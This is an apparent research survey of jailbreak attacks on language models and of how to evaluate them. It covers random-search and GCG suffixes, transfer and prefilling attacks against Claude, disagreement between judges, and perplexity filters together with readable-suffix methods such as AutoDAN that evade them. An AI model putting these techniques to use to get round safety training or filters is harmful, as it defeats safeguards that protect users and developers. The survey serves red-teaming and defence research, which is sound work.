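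Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote the GPT-4o template by hand, watching how the log-probabilities for one example request changed as they edited it. Random search uses the same signal, but here it helped less than the manual editing. The template has two parts, one of which goes in the system prompt. Developers using OpenAI's programming interface can write the system prompt, but ordinary ChatGPT users can't, so the GPT-4o result isn't strictly a single-turn jailbreak that an ordinary user could send.

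The near-perfect scores also come from choosing the best attack for each model. The attack succeeded on R2D2, an open model trained to resist GCG, only after a change of template. Earlier attacks in the paper's comparisons mostly ran with standard settings. Adapting the attack to each model is a fair way to test whether a model can withstand a determined attacker, which was the purpose, but it doesn't predict how well random search would work on a new model without tuning. The 89% average over ten open models in Boreiko and colleagues' tests is probably a better guide to its performance there.

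Random search can also be improved by limiting which tokens it tries. In a 2024 competition, entrants had to find secret triggers in five versions of Llama-2-7B. Each trigger was a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its model comply with any harmful request. With 32,001 tokens to choose from, plain random search was very inefficient. Andriushchenko and colleagues reasoned that training a model on its trigger would have changed its internal representations of the trigger's tokens more than those of other tokens. Because all five models came from the same base model, the researchers could compare these representations across models and keep only the tokens that had changed most. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth.

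Random search over those tokens then found strings nearly as effective as the real triggers. A reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful answers. The total score over the five models was 12.7 with no trigger, −30.2 with the strings found by random search and −37.5 with the real triggers. The winning entry had scored slightly better than −30.2 because it also used gradients on some of the models. The next-best team reached −29.2.

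### Earlier searches without gradients

Researchers had already searched for adversarial prompts by querying models. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) adapted methods from attacks on image classifiers. Its method searched the continuous space of token embeddings and converted each candidate to the nearest real tokens. One string it found made an image model consistently draw dogs when placed in front of a prompt.

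Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidates. In *Open Sesame! Universal Black Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (2023), Lapid, Langberg and Sipper used one to find universal jailbreak suffixes, using only the model's raw output. In each generation, the algorithm scores every candidate, selects the better ones as parents, combines parts of two parents to make new candidates, and changes some of these at random. Random search is roughly a genetic algorithm with a population of one and no combining.

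AutoDAN, also from 2023, applies a genetic algorithm to pieces of readable text, so its jailbreaks look less odd than GCG's. Researchers are still publishing variants. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) evolves suffixes and describes another method, GeneShift, that evolves the scenario around a request.

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) published the method most similar to random search two months before it, in February 2024. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* replaced GCG's gradient shortlist with a small local model that scores thousands of random swaps, and sent only the most promising to the target. The search also stores the best suffixes found so far and always builds on the top one.

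The attack aimed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct output exact harmful strings from AdvBench, which is harder than getting it to comply in its own words. Each step scored 8,192 token swaps on a local model, Mistral 7B, and sent 32 of them to OpenAI. The attack produced 79.6% of the 574 strings for at most 10 cents each and 86.0% for at most 20 cents. Some of this success came from the starting prompt, which simply repeated the target string and was already enough for 28% of the strings. Success fell sharply for targets longer than the 20-token prompt.

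In tests on open models, using the target's own probabilities clearly helped. GCG suffixes made on Vicuna-13B never produced the intended string on Vicuna-7B. Hayase and colleagues succeeded 38.8% of the time when they used Vicuna-13B as the local model and also queried Vicuna-7B. AutoDAN succeeded on one string in 574, though it had less search time.

Hayase and colleagues also described a version that needs no local model. They argued that GCG's gradient is a weak signal, so an attacker can drop it and test random swaps. Their search first tried one swap at every position, then concentrated on the position where the loss fell most. This roughly halved the number of queries.

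### Getting log-probabilities from OpenAI

How well such attacks work on closed models depends on small details of the company's interface. Hayase and colleagues needed the log-probability of a whole target string, but they couldn't get it directly because OpenAI had stopped returning log-probabilities for text in the prompt around September 2023. Instead, they combined the interface's list of the most likely next tokens with a setting that lets customers raise or lower the probability of chosen tokens. In March 2024, OpenAI changed the interface so that this setting no longer affected the list.

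Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote that the change made the earlier attacks ineffective. Hayase and colleagues argued that an attacker could still work out the values as of May 2024, but with more queries and at a much higher cost. Random search avoided the problem because it needs the log-probability of only the first token of the answer.

OpenAI returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. If "Sure" isn't among them, the search has nothing to measure, but the template usually makes it likely enough to be included. Noise was a bigger problem. When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent the same query to GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 times, with the random seed fixed and the model set to choose its most likely token, the log-probabilities still varied.

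Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suffix gives "Sure" a true log-probability of −4.0, but a noisy reading puts it at −3.6. The search records −3.6 as the score to beat. If the next change raises the true value to −3.8 and the reading is accurate, the search rejects the change even though it is an improvement. Noise made the search less efficient on GPT models, but the search still succeeded on most requests.

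### Reaching Claude by transfer and prefilling

Anthropic didn't return log-probabilities, so nobody could run random search on Claude directly. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried two workarounds, reusing a suffix found on GPT-4 and prefilling the opening of Claude's answer. The table gives their results with part of the template in the system prompt. Each extra try samples another answer to the same prompt.

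| Target | Template alone, 1 try | With GPT-4 suffix, 1 try | With GPT-4 suffix, 10 tries | With prefilling, 1 try | With prefilling, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 40% | 52% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 90% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 68% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 70% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
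| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 76% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The transferred suffix greatly increased the attack's success rate on Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It lowered the rate on Claude Instant and made no difference on Claude 2.0, so the template accounts for the 100% success rate that the paper reports for "transfer" to Claude 2.0 (with 100 tries). The suffix failed completely on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 2.1, even with 100 tries.

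The layout of the prompt also mattered. Putting everything in one user message, as a single-turn attack requires, lowered the suffix's first-try success rate to 2% of requests on Claude 2.0 and 4% on Claude 3 Haiku, but raised it from 70% to 86% on Claude 3 Sonnet.

Prefilling needed no search and worked on every model. Claude 2.1 was the most resistant. The attack reached 100% success on it only after 100 tries, and the GPT-4 judge counted some of its harmless answers as jailbreaks. Prefilling worked better with the prompt template. When Andriushchenko and colleagues supplied the opening of the answer but sent the request without the template, a single try succeeded 36% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% on Claude 3 Opus.

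### What companies still offer in 2026

By late 2026, the newest closed models gave much less access to the log-probabilities these attacks relied on. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide tells developers to remove log-probability settings from their requests unless they have switched the model's reasoning off. Developers can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. They can in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so random search presumably remains possible on those two. The restriction seems to date back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, according to a user's post on the company's forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. Even if a company returned log-probabilities for a reasoning model, they would probably be a noisier signal, because the first word of the answer would depend on the reasoning before it, which can differ from one query to the next.

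In July 2025, Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud service (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but within about a year it had withdrawn them from newer models. A developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that they had suddenly stopped working on two Gemini 3 previews. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether this was a bug and was told, without a reason, that it was intended for all 3.X models. According to J_Kvt, Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities.

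Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) confirm that prefilling ended with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Code that still uses prefilling can get an error from Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. Anthropic has also retired several models attacked in 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, Claude 3 Opus in January 2026 and Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026.

None of this affects open-weight models, which still allow both log-probabilities and prefilling.

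An attacker could also run random search on an open model, or on an older closed one that still returns log-probabilities, and try the suffix on a newer model, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did with GPT-4 and Claude. It is unclear whether this would work today. GCG suffixes have rarely transferred to recent closed models, but they were used without a template tuned to the target, so suffixes with one might transfer better. However, developers have been able to train against the published template since 2024, and other fixed disguises did poorly in Franco's tests.

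## How success is counted and why the figures disagree

Zou and colleagues reported that GCG jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 56% of requests. Chao and colleagues reported 2%, although they ran the original code with the same number of steps and candidates. Each team tested 100 requests, and the 95% confidence intervals (about 46% to 66% and 0.2% to 7%) don't overlap, so chance can't explain the gap.

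The two tests used different requests and different rules for success. They may also have differed in system prompt and answer length, which Zou and colleagues don't fully specify.

| | Zou and colleagues | Chao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | First 100 from AdvBench | 100 from JailbreakBench |
| System prompt | Default chat template, no further details | Meta's default, which asks for safe answers |
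| What counts as success | A reasonable attempt to comply, with human judgement where needed | Llama Guard labels the answer unsafe |
| Length of answer | Not given | 150 tokens |

An appendix to Chao and colleagues' paper gives a second success rate for GCG on Llama-2, 54% on 50 requests from AdvBench. GCG's success rate on Vicuna was also much higher there, at 98% compared with 56% on JailbreakBench. So the team could make GCG work on Llama-2, and something about the JailbreakBench test made it fail. The two tests used different requests. They may also have used different judges, but the appendix doesn't name its judge.

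### Matching phrases and reading answers

The judge that needs the least computation checks each answer against a list of phrases and counts it as a jailbreak if none appear. The list that Zou and colleagues used includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot provide", but also "illegal" and "creativity". This rule wrongly counts nonsense or a change of subject as a success, and a full set of harmful instructions as a refusal if they end with a warning that the activity is illegal.

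Other judges read the content. They are either classifiers trained for the job or general chat models with written instructions, and their standards differ. Chao and colleagues instructed Llama Guard to classify an answer as safe if it opens with "Sure" and repeats the request without providing the content. They also had GPT-4 score answers from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a success. A classifier from a 2023 competition does not count vague or very short answers as successes, and it requires actual code when the request is for code.

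Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 100 answers to AdvBench requests, about half of them jailbreaks. Three experts labelled every answer, agreeing 95% of the time, and the majority label counted as correct.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| 2023 competition classifier | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Phrase matching | 80% | 23% | 16% |
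| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Classifier based on BERT, an older language model | 66% | 4% | 74% |

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo received the same instructions, yet one missed 7% of the jailbreaks and the other 51%. The team chose Llama Guard for its main tests because it rarely flagged harmless answers and because other researchers could run the same model. Each group had only about 50 answers, so these error rates are rough, and 7% is just three or four answers.

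Phrase matching and Llama Guard have similar agreement scores but opposite faults. If a judge flags a share $f$ of harmless answers and misses a share $m$ of jailbreaks, a true success rate of $p$ comes out as

$$p_{\text{measured}} = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

With the error rates above, an attack that works 10% of the time scores 29% under phrase matching and 12% under Llama Guard. An attack that works 50% of the time scores 54% and 30%. Phrase matching therefore exaggerates success rates most when an attack rarely works.

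By the same formula, the judge's errors can explain only part of the gap between 56% and 2% for Llama-2. Llama Guard would lower a true rate of 56% to about 33%. To lower it to 2%, it would have to miss nearly all of Llama-2's harmful answers, far more than it missed in the trial.

### The 2025 reappraisal of GCG

Tan and colleagues scored the same GCG attacks with phrase matching and with GPT-4o. They averaged ten runs per request.

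| Model | Requests | Phrase matching | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | AdvBench | – | 4.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Coding | – | 12.3% |

On AdvBench, phrase matching raised the measured success rate by about 30 percentage points. It was useless on gpt-oss-20b, whose written reasoning rarely contains the stock refusal phrases. The study didn't check GPT-4o's judgements against people's, so the true rates are uncertain, but phrase matching's performance in the expert trial makes it plausible that it greatly overstated success here.

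Attacks using coding requests also succeeded less often on larger models, though the difference between the two smaller models was slight when GPT-4o was the judge. The higher success rates on coding requests may be due to their wording, since GPT-4o wrote them and harmful intent is often harder to recognise in a request for a script.

The choice of judge also affects whether a new method looks like progress. Tan and colleagues' variant of GCG raised the phrase-matching score on Llama-3.2-1B from 68.7% to 73.6%, a gain of about one standard deviation between runs, while the score given by GPT-4o barely changed.

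### Nineteen judges

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, applied 19 judges to attacks on Vicuna-7B. The measured success rate ranged from 0% to 95% for GCG and from 2% to 98% for PAIR. Some of the spread comes from judges that are plainly unsuited to the task. ShieldGemma, a Google safety classifier, gave nearly every attack a rate below 5%. But well-established judges disagreed too:

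| Judge | GCG | PAIR | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 97% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46% | 97% | 63% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91% | 94% | 97% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 67% | 18% | 77% |

GPT-5 judges PAIR to be a much stronger attack than GCG, but HarmBench's classifier puts GCG ahead by nearly 50 points. A likely reason is that PAIR disguises requests as stories or professional questions, so the answers need interpretation. A judge may count a fictional treatment as harmful compliance or decide that it never delivers what the original request asked for. Chen and colleagues had no human labels for these answers, so their results can't show which judge is right.

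In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found that they differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. A biased judge can make one model look safer than another. From a published chart, they estimated that OpenAI's o1 had handled 88% of one set of harmful requests safely and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 79%, a statistically significant difference. When people checked the answers, the scores were 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

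### What the benchmarks standardised

Four public benchmarks supply most of the requests in this literature. Each made some part of the test uniform.

| Benchmark | Requests | Rule for success |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 500 requests and 500 exact strings | A reasonable attempt to comply, or an exact match |
| HarmBench (2024) | 200 standard text requests, plus sets involving added context, copyright and images | A trained classifier |
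| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100 requests, ten in each of ten categories | A judge model with a standard prompt |
| StrongREJECT (2024) | 313 requests | A score from 0 to 1 for quality |

AdvBench gave researchers a shared list of requests but no standard judge. Many of the requests are near-duplicates, which is why Chao and colleagues used only 50. Others are poor tests of refusal, such as the questions Beyer and colleagues mention about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. Some developers may be happy for a model to answer those.

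*HarmBench* (2024) aimed to cover a broad set of requests, make tests comparable and measure success reliably, and ran 18 attacks on 33 models. Its classifier agrees with people about as well as GPT-4 does, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the 19-judge comparison, where PAIR's success rate was 18% when judged by the classifier and 96% when judged by GPT-4. Evidently, a judge's accuracy on one collection of answers doesn't guarantee its accuracy on another.

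StrongREJECT addresses a different problem, that a model can comply without being useful. The model may agree and then give two vague sentences, or confidently give instructions that don't work. Zou and colleagues counted a reasonable attempt as a success, partly because models differ in their ability to produce correct instructions, so a wrong answer could still count. StrongREJECT scores responses on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer is, so a vague answer that a yes-or-no judge might count in full scores low. But a convincing answer can still be wrong, and checking that takes someone who knows the subject.

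### Invisible details

Two teams can get different success rates from the same attack even when they use the same requests and judge. Llama-2 begins every answer with a whitespace token that doesn't show in the text. If the attacker's code leaves this token out of the target phrase, GCG optimizes needlessly for making the model skip it. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on 100 HarmBench requests both ways, and the success rate after 250 steps was 91% with the token and 63% without it.

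They then varied other details on Llama-3.1-8B, again with 100 requests:

| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference | 77% |
| Chat template from the Hugging Face library instead of Meta's | 85% |
| Looser filter on token strings that no user could type | 78% |
| Non-English characters and symbols allowed in the suffix | 73% |
| Model weights stored with less precision | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

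The smaller differences could be chance. Leaving out the system message made the attack much less successful. This is surprising because Llama-2's default system prompt explicitly asks for safe answers, so removing it might be expected to help the attack.

The target phrase can also make some models look harder to jailbreak. Beyer and colleagues gave many models a harmless request for a blog post and measured how likely each was to begin its reply with "Sure, here's". For several models with extra safety training, that opening was extremely unlikely, even though there was nothing to refuse. GCG will do poorly against such a model whether or not it is harder to jailbreak, because GCG optimises for a phrase the model doesn't use.

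Several causes together best explain the gap between the Llama-2 figures. The stricter judge could plausibly halve the rate, and the change of requests may account for much of the rest. The protective system prompt can explain part of the gap only if Zou and colleagues ran the model without it, which their paper leaves unclear. A coding error is less likely to be the main cause, given the 54% in the appendix. Neither paper varied these factors one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

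Figures for newer models show the same kind of disagreement. GCG's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 77% in the reference set-up above, 10% in Boreiko and colleagues' comparison and 4% in Chen and colleagues'.

### More tries, higher rates

The 91% and 77% above also reflect a more generous way of counting. Beyer and colleagues tested the current suffix at every step and counted an attack as successful if any of the 250 suffixes worked. The original GCG experiments, by their account, tested only the final suffix.

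If each try independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If an attack has a 10% chance of working on each try and every request is equally hard, the chance that at least one of ten tries works is about 65%. But if one request in ten always works and the rest never do, the success rate is 10% whether the attacker gets one try or ten. Most real tests probably fall somewhere in between, so a rate measured with one try can't be converted into a rate for ten.

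Retries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 7% of harmless answers, independently each time, a model that never complies has a 52% chance of at least one false alarm in ten tries. At phrase matching's error rate of 23%, the chance is 93%. Real errors aren't independent, and flat refusals seem to cause very few. When Chao and colleagues ran PAIR on Claude 2.1, Llama Guard flagged none of about 9,000 answers. False alarms are more likely with evasive or half-compliant answers, which are common in a long search. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking apparent successes by hand, especially when an attack gets many tries.

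Many tests also make the target always choose its most likely next token, so repeating a prompt gives the same answer. Commercial chatbots usually sample the next token instead, so a prompt that fails in the test may work on some attempts in practice, or the reverse.

### Comparing attacks by computing power

A fair comparison needs either equal effort or equal success, but effort is hard to equate because attacks do different kinds of work. PAIR with a limit of 60 prompts tries thousands of times fewer prompts than GCG, which tries 256,000 candidates. But each PAIR prompt requires two models to write text one token at a time, and Beyer and colleagues put the total at up to 60,000 forward passes, about a quarter of GCG's number. The gap is wider when measured in arithmetic operations, because each GCG pass processes the whole prompt.

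Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore counted arithmetic operations. For a model with $N$ parameters processing $L$ tokens, one forward pass costs about

$$C \approx 2NL$$

A forward pass over 100 tokens takes 1.4 trillion operations on a 7-billion-parameter target model. A GCG step with 128 candidates therefore takes roughly 180 trillion, not counting the operations needed to generate an answer.

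Plotting success against the running total of computation gives a curve for each attack. The table summarises each curve by the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, at which the attack has succeeded on half the requests. The success rate after ten steps is in brackets. The template attack picks at random from eight hand-written tricks that Wei and colleagues studied.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
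|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Never (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

Templates took the least effort to break half the requests on every model tested. The extra safety training made Qwen3-4B harder to break with PAIR but easier with GCG, so whether it made the model safer depends on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's suffixes.

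GCG ran for only ten steps of 128 candidates, 0.5% of its usual search, so the test was unlikely to show its full strength. The success rates also depend on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Chen and colleagues measured a 3% success rate for GCG on the same Qwen2.5-7B model, compared with 73% here.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that GCG needed 20 times more computation to succeed on half the requests on Qwen2.5-7B than on the 0.5-billion-parameter version, while templates needed only 2.8 times more. They concluded that size protects against attacks that need a lot of computation but does little against those that need less. Some of that contrast comes from how computation is counted. Each GCG candidate takes 14 times more computation on a model 14 times larger, even if the search needs no extra steps. A template attack needs only one answer from the target per step, and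 its total also includes the judge, whose size doesn't change with the target's. But GCG also succeeded less often on larger models, with its success rate after ten steps falling from 99% to 73%.

### Comparing attacks by calls to the target

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, object that outsiders can't count the operations inside a closed model. They add that access is often the attacker's real constraint there, because companies limit request rates and may suspend accounts that send many suspicious requests. They propose giving every attack the same number of calls to the target and reporting the success rate at each call budget. Computation is a more useful measure when an attacker searches on a private copy of an open model, where nobody limits the calls.

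Which attack succeeds more often can depend on how many calls are allowed. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N, a simple attack that keeps sending randomly altered copies of the request. Within 100 calls, best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. Averaged over five models, best-of-N reached 81.3%, TAP 70.3% and PAIR 60.8%. A set of eight fixed templates that hide the request in code reached 90.7%, with no attacker model and at most eight calls. The targets were Llama 3.1, gpt-oss and GPT-4o models. In Franco's tests on newer Claude models, with much stricter judging, fixed disguises almost never worked.

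Best-of-N's lead at 100 calls may partly come from the judge's mistakes. Each search stopped as soon as Llama Guard 4 flagged an answer as harmful, so Best-of-N, which kept sending new prompts, had more chances to have a harmless answer wrongly counted as a success.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) combines success and effort in a single score, giving less credit to successes that take more steps. With its chosen settings, a success on the first step scores 1 and one that uses every allowed step scores 0.8. An attack that always succeeds, but only on the last allowed step, would therefore score higher than one that succeeds on the first step for 79% of requests and fails on the rest. The second attack would be far more useful to an attacker whose account may be suspended after a few refusals.

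## Perplexity filters

GCG and random search produce suffixes that hardly anyone would type. A perplexity filter exploits this by using a language model to measure how unexpected a prompt is and blocking the prompt if the score is too high. The filter needs no training, and it adds little computation if the target model does the scoring, because that model already calculates the necessary probabilities as it processes the prompt.

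### The formula and the threshold

For a prompt $x$ of $n$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

The exponent is the average negative log-probability per token, in nats. A perplexity of 20 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 20 equally likely options. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold $T$.

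A long stretch of ordinary text can hide a short stretch of gibberish in this average. A windowed filter therefore scores short stretches of $W$ tokens separately and uses the highest score:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_W(x) = \max_{t}\ \exp\left(-\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=t}^{t+W-1} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

The invented numbers below illustrate the difference, using a 10-token window, for a 20-token request and a 20-token suffix surrounded by 500 tokens of ordinary text.

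| Prompt | Average over the whole prompt | Perplexity | Highest window average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone, at 3 nats per token | 3.0 | 20 | 3 |
| Request and suffix, the suffix at 9 nats | 6.0 | 403 | 9 |
| The same with 500 ordinary tokens at 2.5 nats | 2.8 | 16 | 9 |

A plain filter with a threshold of 100 would block the second prompt but pass the third, which has a lower perplexity than the bare request. In both prompts, the window over the suffix still averages 9 nats per token, a perplexity of about 8,100.

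### GCG behind the filter

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both versions, along with several other simple defences, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set the plain threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, and the windowed threshold at the highest score of any 10-token window in those requests. By design, neither filter blocks harmful requests without a suffix, so the model's safety training has to deal with those.

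The suffixes came from a GCG search on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. They were tested on five open models, and the filters used each model's own perplexity scores for the prompts. The windowed filter caught every attack, while the plain filter missed 1% of them on ChatGLM-6B and none on the other four models.

The filters also flagged harmless prompts. The plain filter flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed rate varied from 2.5% on ChatGLM to 16% on Guanaco. Even the average is high for a service where nearly all users are harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that catches every attack and flags 8.9% of other prompts raises about 89 false alarms for each attack it catches. Jain and colleagues considered these false-positive rates untenable for a filter that simply rejects prompts.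 They suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

### Perplexity and length together

Short prompts are especially prone to false alarms because a single odd token can dominate the average. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "This film is good", which has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2. Doubling the last letter raises it to 1,045.

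Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG prompts and some 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, and high scores often came from code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

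GCG prompts are longer because each contains a full request and a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens, using LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. They compared it with plain thresholds using the F2 score, which gives more weight to the share of attacks caught than to the share of alarms that are correct.

| Detector | F2 score, all attacks | F2 score, GCG attacks only |
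|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set but missed all 23 hand-written jailbreaks. Its scores imply about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. That is far lower than the rates Jain and colleagues measured, though the two teams used different prompts and scoring models.

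The good result on GCG may not carry over to other suffix attacks. All the GCG prompts came from one model and used the default 20-token suffix, so they had similar lengths, and the classifier could learn that combination of length and perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas did not test what happens when an attacker shortens the suffix or surrounds it with ordinary text, which would change both the length and the perplexity.

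### Adding perplexity to the attack

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that also has low perplexity. Jain and colleagues tried this by changing GCG's loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$ is the usual loss on the affirmative opening, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$ penalises unlikely text, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the prompts almost always passed the plain filter, but the attack lost most of its force. The 20-token suffixes succeeded on an average of 32% of requests, whereas ordinary GCG had reached 79% on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco. With larger values of $\alpha$, the attack soon did worse than sending the request with no suffix at all.

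The windowed filter was harder to pass, and the result depended on the length of the suffix.

| Suffix length, with $\alpha = 0.1$ | Attack success rate without a filter | Share passing a 10-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

Attacks with a 10-token suffix had the highest rates of both success and passing the filter. If the two were independent, about 17% of these attacks would both succeed and pass, compared with 5% of those with a 20-token suffix. Some of these successes were not due to the suffix, since Guanaco complied with 31% of the requests without one.

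Jain and colleagues were surprised that such a simple defence held up, because attackers had easily defeated similar detectors for images, where they can adjust every pixel slightly. Jain and colleagues warned that better text optimisers might defeat perplexity filters too.

### Jailbreaks in ordinary language

PAIR's prompts are ordinary sentences, so a filter for odd text has much less to detect. Chao and colleagues tested PAIR and GCG against a perplexity filter whose threshold was the highest perplexity of any JailbreakBench request. Both attacks were static, meaning that their prompts were built on undefended models and then sent through the filter. The GCG suffixes used on the two GPT models were transferred from Vicuna.

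| Attack | Filter | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 56% | 2% | 57% | 4% |
| GCG | Perplexity | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 88% | 4% | 51% | 48% |
| PAIR | Perplexity | 81% | 3% | 17% | 40% |

The filter stopped nearly all successful GCG attacks but made little difference to PAIR, except on GPT-3.5, where it blocked two thirds of PAIR's successes. The filter can therefore catch some readable prompts, but an attacker can avoid most of its effect by using PAIR.

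*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) confirmed on newer models that hand-written jailbreaks also get through perplexity filters. The study collected 100 readable jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and tried them on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. Its perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 recorded tests. This is weaker evidence than the number suggests, because the tests reused the same 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds. A separate rule based on token ratios filtered out 803 of the 3,000, but 346 were successful jailbreaks that passed unflagged.

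Automatic attacks can also aim for low-perplexity text. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) reports perplexities of about 6 to 320 for plain AdvBench requests and 12 to 270 for AutoDAN prompts, so no threshold could separate the two. Most GCG prompts scored above 6,000. Two unrelated attacks are called AutoDAN, and they achieve low perplexity in different ways.

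### Writing a readable suffix token by token

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced a gradient attack like GCG in *AutoDAN*. They argued that GCG struggles to produce readable text because it starts with a fixed number of tokens and swaps them in any order, so changing an early word can make everything after it nonsensical. Their attack instead writes the suffix from left to right, as a language model writes an answer, and chooses each token in two steps.

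It first shortlists tokens by adding two scores: the gradient's estimate of how much a token would help the jailbreak, and the token's log-probability given the text so far. It then calculates the exact value of

$$w \log p(\text{target phrase} \mid \text{text so far}, v) + \log p(v \mid \text{text so far})$$

for each token $v$ on the shortlist, where $w$ sets the weight of the jailbreak goal. The attack samples from the shortlist, favouring tokens with high totals.

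The sum automatically gives the attack more freedom where the language allows it. Zhu and colleagues point out that many words can follow "by", but after "by inject" the only natural continuation is usually "ing". With invented scores:

| Text so far | Candidate | Jailbreak term | Readability term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by | using | −4.0 | −1.6 | −5.6 |
| by | playing | −3.0 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
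| by inject | ing | −4.0 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| by inject | lamp | −3.0 | −12.0 | −15.0 |

In both cases, the second candidate is better for the jailbreak by 1 nat. That makes "playing" the top choice after "by", but is far too little for "lamp" to beat "ing".

The finished suffixes had lower perplexity than typical harmless prompts and still jailbroke the models at high rates. GCG with a perplexity penalty could not achieve both. Effective readable suffixes therefore did exist, and the difficulty that Jain and colleagues ran into was a weakness of GCG's search. Some of the suffixes used tricks familiar from hand-written jailbreaks, although the search was given no examples of them. Suffixes built on a single open model also transferred better to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than GCG's did.

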